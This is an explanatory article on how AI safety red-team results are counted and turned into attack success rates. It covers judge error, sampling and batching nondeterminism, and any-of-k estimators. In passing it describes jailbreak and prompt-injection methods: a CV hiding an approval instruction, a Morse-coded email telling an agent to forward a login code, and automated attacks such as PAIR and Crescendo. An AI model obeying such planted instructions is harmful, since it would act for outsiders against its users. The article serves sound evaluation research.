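# Repeated runs and per-category results in AI safety and security testing

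## What a safety test counts, and how the counts become a rate

Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test the safety and security of AI systems by attacking them. They try to make a chatbot give help that it should refuse, or to make an AI agent (a system that acts for a user through tools such as email or a web browser) follow an outsider's instructions, and they count how often they succeed. They usually report a single figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that the tester judges to have succeeded. The meaning of this figure depends on how the tester counts attempts.

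The wider practice is called red teaming, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025) as a structured effort to find a system's flaws, often by adversarial methods. Much red teaming produces no rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that testers often want only an existence proof, an example showing that some bad behaviour is possible. People calculate rates when they want to compare one model with another, or the same model before and after a fix.

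In jailbreaking, the system's own user words or disguises a request to get past the restrictions on what the model may produce. Prompt injection works on applications that combine their designer's instructions and untrusted text in one prompt. The attacker puts text in the untrusted part that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

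### From a goal to a rate

A test starts with a goal, which is one harmful outcome the tester tries to obtain, such as getting the model to answer one forbidden request or follow one planted instruction. In a jailbreak test, the goal might be to get help building a phishing website. The tester then makes an attempt, which is one try at one goal. They send the request, usually after changing it in some way, and the model responds. A judge decides whether the response counts as a successful attack. The judge can be a person, another language model or a fixed rule, such as one that counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of the phrases on a list of refusals. Any of these judges can be wrong. The verdict is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for an unsuccessful one.

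When a test targets an AI agent, one attempt is a whole session. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes one such test by the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its staff used AgentDojo, a testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging application Slack and a bank. The user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the tester hides a malicious one in data the agent encounters while working. The attempt counts as a success if the agent completes the malicious task. The result therefore depends on what the agent did, whereas a jailbreak judge has only text to assess.

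Suppose a tester makes k attempts at each of n goals, and goal i yields sᵢ successes. The same counts give at least three different rates:

- The one-attempt rate is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over goals. The tester estimates it as (1/n) × Σ (sᵢ/k).
- The any-of-k rate is the share of goals for which at least one of the k attempts succeeds, so the share with sᵢ ≥ 1.
- The all-of-k rate is the share of goals for which every one of the k attempts succeeds, so the share with sᵢ = k.

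A goal with 3 successes in 10 attempts adds 0.3 to the sum in the first formula. It counts as a success in the any-of-10 rate and a failure in the all-of-10 rate.

All of these can appear in print as "attack success rate". Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define a common version as an any-of-k rate in which the tester may stop once an attempt has worked. They stress that it is a fraction of goals, not of responses. Chouldechova and colleagues call the name misleading for the same reason, since readers naturally take it to mean the fraction of attacks that worked. More specific labels don't help much. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one well-known paper uses "Top-1" for a rate that lets the attacker use a different attack on each goal, while another uses it for the score of the single best attack applied to every goal.

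No official vocabulary settles what a safety test counts or how the counts become a rate. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), NIST described consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge and invited the public to suggest terms for the field to standardise. The best-practice document of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, NAAIMES (2026), excludes red-team testing from its scope.

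### Layers, and three ways of sorting

The verdicts are grouped at several levels. Each attempt belongs to a goal, each goal belongs to a larger group, and all of them belong to a run, which is one complete pass through the test set. These levels matter because a tester who tries one request ten times learns a lot about that request but little about any other.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* gives an example from capability testing. It compares two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult questions for language models. One consists of word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether a logical argument is valid. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent when given the same question repeatedly, but some questions were much harder for them than others. On the logic problems,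 difficulty differed less between questions, and the answers to any one question varied more. A tester who keeps only the average over all answers cannot recover this difference between the tasks.

Testers can sort the same attempts into larger groups by technique, subject or point of entry. An attack family is a group of attacks that share a technique, such as role play or multi-turn escalation (a conversation that starts innocently and gradually leads to the forbidden request). Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks that differ in technique, including translation into little-used languages, fictional scenarios and persuasion. A harm category is a group of goals that share a subject, such as fraud or weapons. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a set of 160 requests that its makers had sorted into 16 harm categories, including adult content and political activities, based on companies'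 usage policies. A surface is the place where an attack enters a system, such as a web page, a code repository or an email.

Each attempt can be classified by family, category and surface. If an email hides a Morse code instruction to forward the user's login code, the family is encoding, the category might be account theft and the surface is email. A results table with one row for each of these would count the attempt three times, so the rows would not add up to the total. NIST's taxonomy avoids this problem by listing the attacker's techniques, objectives and capabilities under separate headings. For example, it classifies control over a document that the model will read as a capability, whatever the attacker writes in it.

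The same goal can also appear in more than one family. Nguyen and colleagues put the same 50 requests through all eight of their attacks, so every goal appears in every family. Other designs give each family its own goals, and a family with easier goals will then look stronger. Readers therefore need to know which design the tester used before they compare families.

### One test, three true sentences

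A hypothetical test has five attack families, A to E. Each family has 20 goals of its own, and the tester makes 10 attempts at each goal. One run therefore contains 100 goals and 1,000 attempts.

| Attack family | Goals | Attempts | Successes | One-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 20 | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| C | 20 | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| D | 20 | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| E | 20 | 200 | 66 | 33% |
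| All | 100 | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

A developer could truthfully report from the same 1,000 verdicts that 8% of attempts succeeded, that the median success rate across the five families was 2%, or that one technique succeeded in 33% of attempts. A buyer who saw only one of these figures would form a quite different picture of the system from a buyer who saw only another.

Most of the gap comes from family E, which accounts for 66 of the 80 successes. If the tester had left it out, the pooled rate for the same system would have been 14 out of 800, or 1.75%.

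The table also doesn't show how the successes are spread across the goals within each family. The 66 successes in family E could come from as few as 7 of its 20 goals or from all 20, so its any-of-10 rate could be anywhere from 35% to 100%.

### Estimate and estimand

People usually care about the 1,000 attempts because they want to learn something about the system that holds beyond the test. In statistics, the estimand is the true quantity they want to know, and the estimate is the figure meant to capture it.

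Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with a hypothetical clinical trial. After three years, 40% of the patients on the standard treatment are alive, against 65% of the patients on a new one. The higher survival rate on the new treatment is a fact about those patients. Concluding that the new treatment is better also requires using the two percentages as estimates for a much larger population of patients, and accepting three-year survival as a fair sign of a better treatment, even though side effects or cost might favor the standard one.

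Suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one. Enrolling more patients would make both estimates more precise but would not make the comparison valid, because the estimands differ. Patients on the new treatment would have had one year less in which to die. The gap could be statistically significant and still give a doctor no reason to switch treatments. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that any reasonable medical study would do this, but they find the equivalent in published work on jailbreaks, including a comparison in which one method had 392 tries at each goal and the other had one.

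A single figure can also estimate more than one quantity. NIST's statistical work distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second, because the second carries extra uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Similarly, the 8% in the invented test can estimate the rate for those 100 goals or for all the harmful things somebody might ask for. The estimate for the 100 goals is uncertain only because the system's responses vary. The broader estimate also depends on how the tester picked the goals, and if they looked for requests that seemed likely to work, it may be poor however many attempts they make.

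### Why the threat model comes first

Choosing an estimand requires specifying the kind of attack the figure describes. A threat model does this by stating who attacks, with what access, how many attempts they get and what counts as success. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formal version with three parts. The first is a criterion for whether a response is really an instance of the undesirable behaviour. The second is a distribution over goals, which defines the harmful requests of interest and the weight of each. The third is the set of conditions on the attacker, such as resources and information. Together with a rule for combining attempts, these parts define the estimand as the probability that a goal drawn from that distribution is achieved under those conditions.

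In the actual test, the judge stands in for the criterion, and the list of requests stands in for the distribution of goals. Testers can check how good a stand-in is only if somebody has first written down what it stands for. A precise criterion is not enough, as Chouldechova and colleagues show with a deliberately silly one that defines unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply it without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

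The conditions set for the attacker can change a rate as much as any property of the system. In CAISI's test of an agent running on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks hijacked the agent in 11% of cases in the office setting. Staff of CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on some of the user tasks and tried them on others they had held back. The strongest of these succeeded in 81% of cases. The model is old, so neither rate is a guide to current agents, but both were sound when CAISI obtained them, the first for an attacker who reuses known methods and the second for one who has time to study the target. If a report had given either rate without describing the attacker, readers would have had to guess which kind of attacker it applied to.

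The conditions should also include the attack's own settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) point out that most jailbreak methods have adjustable settings, such as the number of conversation rounds, and that papers tend to report results for only a few of the possible combinations. In their experiments with two attack families and three open models, success rates varied substantially across combinations.

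When the tester describes the attacker matters as well as what the description says. In the invented test, 8% is the right figure for an attacker who picks one of the five families at random and tries once, while 33% is right for an attacker who already knows that family E works best. Writing down the attacker beforehand commits the tester to one of these figures. A tester who waits for the results can describe whichever attacker fits the more convenient figure, and a reader of the report would have no way to tell.

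## Why the same test gives different results when it is run again

A test can give different results when it is run twice, even if the tester keeps the threat model, the goals and the rule for combining attempts the same. In each run, an attack method produces a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge labels the answer. Chance can affect every one of these steps, and a model on a hosted service may also change between runs.

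To find out how much of the variation comes from one stage, the tester saves every stage's output, runs that stage several times on the same saved input, and looks at how much its output varies. Rerunning only the whole chain shows the total variation but not where it came from.

### Sampling by the target model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws a token according to these probabilities, using a random number generator whose starting number is called the seed.

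Suppose a model's first token can only be one that opens a refusal or one that opens a compliant answer, and the refusal token's score is higher by 2. For the same request, the model complies about 12% of the time at temperature 1.0, 5% at 0.7, and 0.1% at 0.3. At temperature 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), so the model should refuse every time.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first published December 2025) measured how often random sampling changes the outcome of a safety test. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, without any jailbreak, to four models whose weights anyone can download. Each model received every request at four temperatures with five seeds each, which gave 20 responses per request and 70,080 in all. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.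 Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 settings.

This range mixes two effects. If a model always refuses a request at temperature 0 and always answers it at temperature 1.0, the request counts as changing label even though the model is perfectly consistent at each temperature. For a tester who works at one temperature, the more relevant figure is the share of requests whose label changed across the five seeds at that temperature:

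| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often a single response gets the same label as the majority of the five responses, this time with a larger Llama model as the judge. Agreement was 98.7% at greedy decoding, 95.1% at temperature 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because the single response is one of the five used to determine the majority label.

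Instability varies with the subject of the request. For Llama, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of their 20 labels agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Some of the instability also comes from the boundary between refusals and partial answers. Larsen found that the average share of requests that changed label across the 20 settings fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial answers were counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when they were counted as refusals instead.

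Individual labels can change between runs without changing the overall rate, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a model always refuses 80 of 100 goals and has an even chance of answering each of the other 20, about ten goals will change label from one run to the next, but the one-attempt rate will usually stay within four or five points of 10%. Larsen's compliance rate was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1.0, where the labels were least stable. Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is not enough for a reliable safety assessment. That conclusion is strongest for claims about particular goals. One attempt per goal is much more reliable for estimating an average over several hundred goals.

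All four models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and Larsen leaves open whether larger or closed models behave the same way. The requests were also plain, so the percentages may not hold for jailbreaks, which deliberately push a model towards the edge of refusing. A tester can get the figure for another system by sending identical prompts at a fixed temperature, changing only the seed, and labelling the responses with a judge whose own variation they have measured.

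### What still varies at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different text when it is run again, even with greedy decoding, which removes the random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces most of this remaining variation to the way servers group requests.

Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The many processor cores in a graphics chip (GPU) work at the same time and may finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He points out that this can't be the main cause of the differing results, as many engineers had thought, because a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication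 on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

A server processes requests that arrive at about the same time together, as a batch. Its kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, add numbers in whichever order is fastest for a batch of that size. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can change the order of addition and, with it, the last digits of a token's score. When two tokens are nearly tied, this is enough to change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may be different.

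He asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. These kernels are slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of the kernels. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt batch-invariant kernels.

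*The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes between a fixed seed, which controls the sampling, and batch-invariant serving, which controls the arithmetic. A tester who works above temperature 0 and wants exact repeats therefore needs both. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical differences also shift the probabilities from which the software samples. The shifts were negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the probability of the top-ranked token varied several times more in BF16, a common 16-bit format, than in FP16, which keeps more digits.

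How much this matters for a safety test is less clear. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the effect as large enough to invalidate benchmark procedures that ignore it. The direct evidence on refusals shows a smaller effect. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, compared responses to the same prompts at different batch sizes, with the temperature at 0. In three small models, automatic scoring suggested that the safety label changed in 0.51% of cases. A reviewer then read 63 apparent changes and found that only 17 were genuine, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. Most of the others were scoring errors, caused by things like a reworded refusal. Across a wider set of 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from 0 to 2.39%.

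Kadadekar also reran 55 cases that had looked sensitive to batch size, and 22 changed label with standard software but none did with batch-invariant kernels. This is good evidence that batch size caused the changes, though only for one serving setup and models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The 0.16% figure also depends on a single reviewer's judgement. Across the 15 models, changes towards refusal outnumbered changes towards compliance by 159 to 81, but in a separate experiment on mixed batches, 28 of 31 changes were towards compliance, so a tester can't assume that the changes will cancel out for a particular model.

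In Larsen's table, 5 to 12% of requests changed label at temperature 0, far more than Kadadekar found. The two figures measure different things, since Larsen counted a request if any of five responses got a different label. Part of the gap also comes from randomness in Larsen's judge.

Customers of a hosted model can't choose its kernels or see its batches. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two of Anthropic's hosted models at temperature 0. Responses from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched exactly in 98.5% of comparisons, and those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 58.5%. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports a similar check on OpenAI's service with fixed seeds, in which divergences were sparse and concentrated at a few token positions.

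A tester can check whether the target model is a source of variation by repeating the same prompts at temperature 0 and comparing the texts before looking at any labels. If the texts are identical, the target did not cause any change in the result. If they differ and the tester runs the model locally, repeating the prompts with batch-invariant kernels will show whether batching was the cause.

### Seeds in the attack

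Many attack methods are themselves random, so the same method and goal produce different prompts from run to run. Monteuuis and colleagues studied four such methods. One, Best-of-N, randomly changes the wording of a request until a version works. The other three, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, use a second language model to write and revise the prompts. They tested the methods on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and used two versions of Llama Guard, a model built to classify harmful text, as judges.

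One study ran each attack with five seeds. For most combinations of attack, target and judge, the success rate differed by at most 20 percentage points between seeds. For Best-of-N with the larger judge, it differed by up to 50 points under the study's strictest counting rule. The study attributes part of this variation to using only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moves the rate by ten points.

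The size of the study's test set is unclear. The results section refers to ten prompts, but the error margins in an appendix are based on 1,000 prompts and five seeds. Ten prompts and five seeds would give 50 cases, each worth two percentage points. Nearly all the percentages in the results are even numbers, which fits the smaller set. If the set was that small, margins based on 5,000 cases would be about ten times too narrow. The large effects are probably real, but readers shouldn't put much weight on the difference between, say, 12 and 18 points.

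Random search can also select a prompt that worked only by luck, and running more seeds doesn't solve this. Suppose an attack tries 100 variants of a request and each has a 2% chance of working. There is an 87% chance that at least one works, and the tester records that variant as a successful jailbreak. When somebody else sends the same variant, it still works only 2% of the time. Monteuuis and colleagues reduced this effect by accepting a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row during the search, instead of the usual one. These prompts did 12 to 30 points better on a later test that also required ten harmful verdicts in a row.

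A tester can isolate the attack's contribution to the variation by generating several sets of prompts from different seeds and scoring them all with the same target and judge. Reusing one fixed set of prompts removes the attack's randomness from the comparison. However, the results then measure only how well a system withstands those particular prompts, and they don't reflect an attack method's ability to find new ones.

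### The judge's own randomness

A language model used as a judge also has a temperature, so it can label the same response harmful on one call and safe on the next. Monteuuis and colleagues illustrate this with ten responses, seven clearly harmful and three borderline, where each borderline response is equally likely to get either label. One round of judging can give a success rate from 70% to 100%, even though the attack and the responses are fixed.

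The experiments compared a rule that requires one harmful verdict with a rule that requires ten out of ten (an all-of-k rate applied to verdicts). The stricter rule lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. For PAIR, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when the judge ran at temperature 0.

This last result also shows that the drop of 12 to 24 points reflects how consistent the judge is, not how often the attack would work again on the target. A judge at temperature 0 gives the same response the same verdict every time, so ten verdicts are no different from one. If the target had produced a fresh response for each verdict, some of the drop would have remained. The paper opens with the question of how often an attack works again, citing a jailbreak prompt that worked in only 5 of 10 attempts.

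The paper is inconsistent about the effect of the judge's temperature. The introduction says that raising it from 0 to 1.0 "inflates" the success rate from a single verdict by up to 54 points. The results section instead reports a fall of up to 54 points under the ten-verdict rule, from 86% to 32% for Crescendo. The fall is more plausible, because a noisier judge makes the ten-verdict rule much harder to satisfy. If a judge flags a response as harmful with probability 0.9, the chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

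The same arithmetic casts doubt on the paper's claim that the ten-verdict rule corrects an upward bias. The rule removes borderline responses that the judge flagged by chance, but it also removes many harmful responses that the judge missed just once. Whether a single verdict overstates the true rate depends on how the judge's verdicts compare with the correct ones, and we can't determine that by comparing the judge's verdicts with each other.

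To separate the judge's inconsistency from the model's, Larsen looked at requests for which all the responses were identical to the last character. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses at temperature 0 for 154 of the 876 requests, and the judge still gave mixed labels for 9 of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such requests. At least 9 of the 81 label changes recorded for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge alone. If the judge was inconsistent equally often on the remaining requests, it would account for about 50 of the 81. This is a rough extrapolation, since identical responses may be easier or harder to judge than others, but it suggests that much of the model's apparent instability could come from the judge.

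A tester can measure the judge's noise without running new attacks by sending each saved response to the judge several times and counting how often the verdicts disagree. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 or taking the majority of several verdicts can reduce the noise.

### Changes to a hosted model

A company that hosts a model may replace it under the same name, compress it to save memory, or change the hidden instructions and filters around it. Monteuuis and colleagues used only open models, partly because commercial providers don't disclose how their filters work. These filters can determine the result of a safety test, because a blocked response counts as a refusal whatever the model would have written.

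The same model weights can perform differently depending on how they are served. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites differences in performance between providers that host identical open models, and attributes them to factors such as prompt templates, compression and serving software. A provider that changes one of these between two runs of a test could cause a similar difference in the results.

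Repeating a test ten times in one afternoon won't reveal a change in a hosted model's version, since all ten runs use the same one. A tester can look for such a change by saving the responses to a fixed set of prompts and sending the prompts again at intervals. If the new results differ from the saved ones by more than same-day runs differed from each other, the system has probably changed. The tester can check the judge, which is often a hosted model too, by having it label the old responses again. If more labels change than in earlier relabeling, the judge has changed. When comparing two systems, the tester can alternate between them in short blocks so that a change in the judge affects both about equally.

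### Noise and bias

Most of the variation described so far is noise. It pushes the result up in some runs and down in others, so the average of many runs settles on a stable value. Bias pushes every run in the same direction, so repeating the test only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. For example, a judge at temperature 0 has almost no noise, but if it misclassifies a certain kind of refusal as compliance, it will do so every time.

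Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the bias that a judge introduces. Let α be the true share of attempts that succeed. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of successful attempts that it labels as successful. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attempts that it labels as successful. An attempt can enter the reported count in two ways:

- The attack succeeds and the judge recognises it, which happens in TPR × α of attempts.
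- The attack fails and the judge labels it a success anyway, which happens in FPR × (1 − α) of attempts.

Adding them up gives

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all goals. Chouldechova and colleagues apply it to two equally safe systems, A and B. Attacks succeed half the time on each, and the judge labels 80% of responses correctly on each. Yet the expected measured success rate is 46% for A and 60% for B, a 14-point gap that more attempts would not close. The gap arises because the judge misses more successful attacks on A and wrongly counts more failed attacks as successes on B. A TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on A give 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46, while a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on B give 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60.

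Judges make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two common judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful output, but rarely made this error with other models. Judges' errors can also depend on the attack. Some attacks add gibberish to a request, which may lead the model to produce confused text. If a judge takes that text for compliance, the attack looks stronger than it is.

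False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, and the true attack success rate is 4%, the reported rate will average 8.4%. If the developer then fixes most of the weaknesses and the true rate drops to 1%, the reported rate will average about 5.9%. The true rate has fallen by three quarters, but the reported rate has fallen by less than a third, and most of the remaining reported successes are the judge's mistakes.

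### How far judges disagree

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu (2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters in Garak, an open-source scanner that security teams use. Garak sends a model large sets of prepared attacks and labels the responses automatically with built-in judges, most of which are fixed rules. The researchers ran 25 of its attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 responses. They labelled each response twice, once with Garak's own judge and once with the language model Grok-4.1. Because both judges labelled the same responses, any difference came from the judges.

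The two judges gave opposite verdicts, one reporting a success and the other a failure, on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories. In six categories they disagreed on more than half of the responses, and in one of these, called "misleading", they disagreed on 97%.

Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is right, so Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the responses from the 22 categories. Garak's judges matched it 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched it 89% of the time. These figures measure agreement with another language model, which may share some of Grok's errors, although the paper calls them accuracy. As a check, the first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them.

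The results don't justify replacing every rule with a language model. Garak's own judges did better than Grok-4.1 in 4 of the 22 categories. A majority vote of three language models was slightly less accurate than Grok-4.1 alone (88.1% against 89.3%). Voting removes only the errors that the judges make independently, and two weaker judges can outvote a better one.

Erez and colleagues also report that success rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. This margin is the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagree. Rates would vary by the full margin only if every disagreement went the same way.

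In Larsen's data, two judges labelled the same 35,005 responses and agreed on 89.1% of them. One found compliance in 5.6% of the responses and the other in 8.3%, which is almost 50% higher. Labelling more responses wouldn't have closed that gap.

### Correcting the rate by hand

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can turn the formula around and solve it for the true rate:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

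For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for system B it gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, so the false difference disappears. The correction works only if the judge is more likely to flag a real success than a failure. If TPR and FPR are close together, the tester divides by a small number, and small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result.

The error rates have to come from responses that people have labelled. In the invented test from the first section, the judge flagged 80 of 1,000 attempts. Suppose the tester reads all 80 and finds that 60 are genuine successes. They then read 200 of the 920 unflagged responses, chosen at random, and find 2 successes that the judge missed. At that rate, there would be about 9 missed successes among all 920. The corrected total is about 69 successes, or 6.9%, compared with the 8% the judge reported. The formula gives the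 same answer with a TPR of about 87% and an FPR of about 2.1%.

Reading all the flagged responses is sensible when successes are rare, because 200 responses picked from the whole test would have included only about 16 of them. The estimate of missed successes is the weak point. If the tester had found none in the 200, the corrected rate would have been 6.0%, and if they had found five, it would have been 8.3%. The correction removes bias but adds some noise, which a larger hand-labelled sample would reduce.

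If the sample is random and comes from the same responses as the reported rate, the tester can correct that rate without TPR or FPR by subtracting the net share of responses wrongly counted as successes. In the 200 responses from *When Scanners Lie*, GPT-5.2 counted 10 failures as successes and 4 successes as failures. It was wrong on 7% of the responses, but some of these errors cancel, leaving 6 extra successes. The tester would therefore subtract 3 percentage points from the success rate based on GPT-5.2's judgments.

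The shortcut and the formula both assume that the human labels are correct. In *When Scanners Lie*, one person assigned those labels, and another might have labelled some responses differently, especially partial answers. The labelled responses must also come from the system and attack that the tester wants to assess. If the tester had measured the judge's errors only on system A and used them to correct the 60% for system B, the formula would have estimated a true rate of 73%, which is further from the actual 50% than the uncorrected 60%.

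## From one attempt to many: three ways to count success

A tester who trusts the judge's verdicts still has to decide how to combine the attempts at each goal. The one-attempt, any-of-k and all-of-k rates can differ widely for the same system because each describes a different kind of attack.

The one-attempt rate fits a single accidental exposure, as when an agent opens a web page that contains a planted instruction. The any-of-k rate fits a persistent attacker who needs only one of k tries to work, such as someone who keeps asking a chatbot the same forbidden question. The all-of-k rate fits an attack that has to work every time. Someone who sells a jailbreak prompt needs it to work for every buyer, and a fraud that depends on an agent approving five payments in a row fails if the agent refuses one.

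Let p be the chance that one attempt at a particular goal succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the next. Then:

- A single attempt succeeds with probability p.
- At least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, because each attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k.
- All k attempts succeed with probability p^k.

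For a goal with p = 10%, an attacker with ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once and a one in ten billion chance of succeeding every time.

The rate for a whole test is the average of these probabilities over its goals. Averaging p first and then applying the formula gives an any-of-k rate that is too high and an all-of-k rate that is too low, unless all the goals are equally hard. As k grows, the any-of-k rate approaches the share of goals for which an attempt can ever succeed, and the all-of-k rate approaches the share for which every attempt succeeds, as Monteuuis and colleagues show.

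### Estimating the rates from a limited number of attempts

Nobody observes p directly. Suppose the tester makes n attempts at a goal and c of them succeed. The obvious way to estimate the any-of-k rate is to put c/n into the formula in place of p, but this gives too low a figure on average. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, credit a better estimator to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on models that write computer code:

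any-of-k estimate for one goal = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The estimate is therefore the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one success. Unlike the simple formula, it is unbiased. The matching estimator for the all-of-k rate is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

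Suppose a goal has one success in ten attempts, and an attacker gets five attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from the ten, and 126 of them leave out the success, so the estimated chance of at least one success is 50%. Putting 10% into the simple formula gives 41%. This is lower because the formula is equivalent to drawing five attempts with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice and the success missed.

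The estimator needs at least as many attempts per goal as the attacker gets, so ten attempts aren't enough to estimate an any-of-100 rate without further assumptions. It also needs a fixed number of attempts. A tester who stops at the first success saves money and can still report whether any attempt succeeded, but can't calculate the all-of-k rate.

Judge errors build up as k grows. Suppose a system never complies with a goal, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its responses as successes. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 10% over ten attempts and 63% over 100. A false positive rate that barely affects the one-attempt success rate can therefore account for most of the any-of-100 rate. A tester who reports results for a large k should have a person check at least one response marked successful for each goal counted as achieved.

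### Why the spread across goals matters

In the invented test from the first section, family E had 66 successes in 200 attempts, spread over 20 goals in some way that the results table didn't show. In one extreme, every goal falls 33% of the time. In the other, six goals fall every time, a seventh falls 60% of the time and the remaining 13 never fall. The one-attempt rate is 33% in both cases, but the other rates are very different:

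| Attempts (k) | Any-of-k, even spread | Any-of-k, seven goals | All-of-k, even spread | All-of-k, seven goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 55% | 34% | 11% | 32% |
| 5 | 86% | 35% | 0.4% | 30% |
| 10 | 98% | 35% | under 0.01% | 30% |

If successes are spread evenly across goals, an attacker who keeps trying can achieve almost all of them, but no single attack is dependable. If seven goals account for all the successes, retrying adds almost nothing, and an attacker who knows which goals are weak can rely on them. A developer would also fix the two systems differently, since the second has a few specific weaknesses and the first is slightly weak on every goal.

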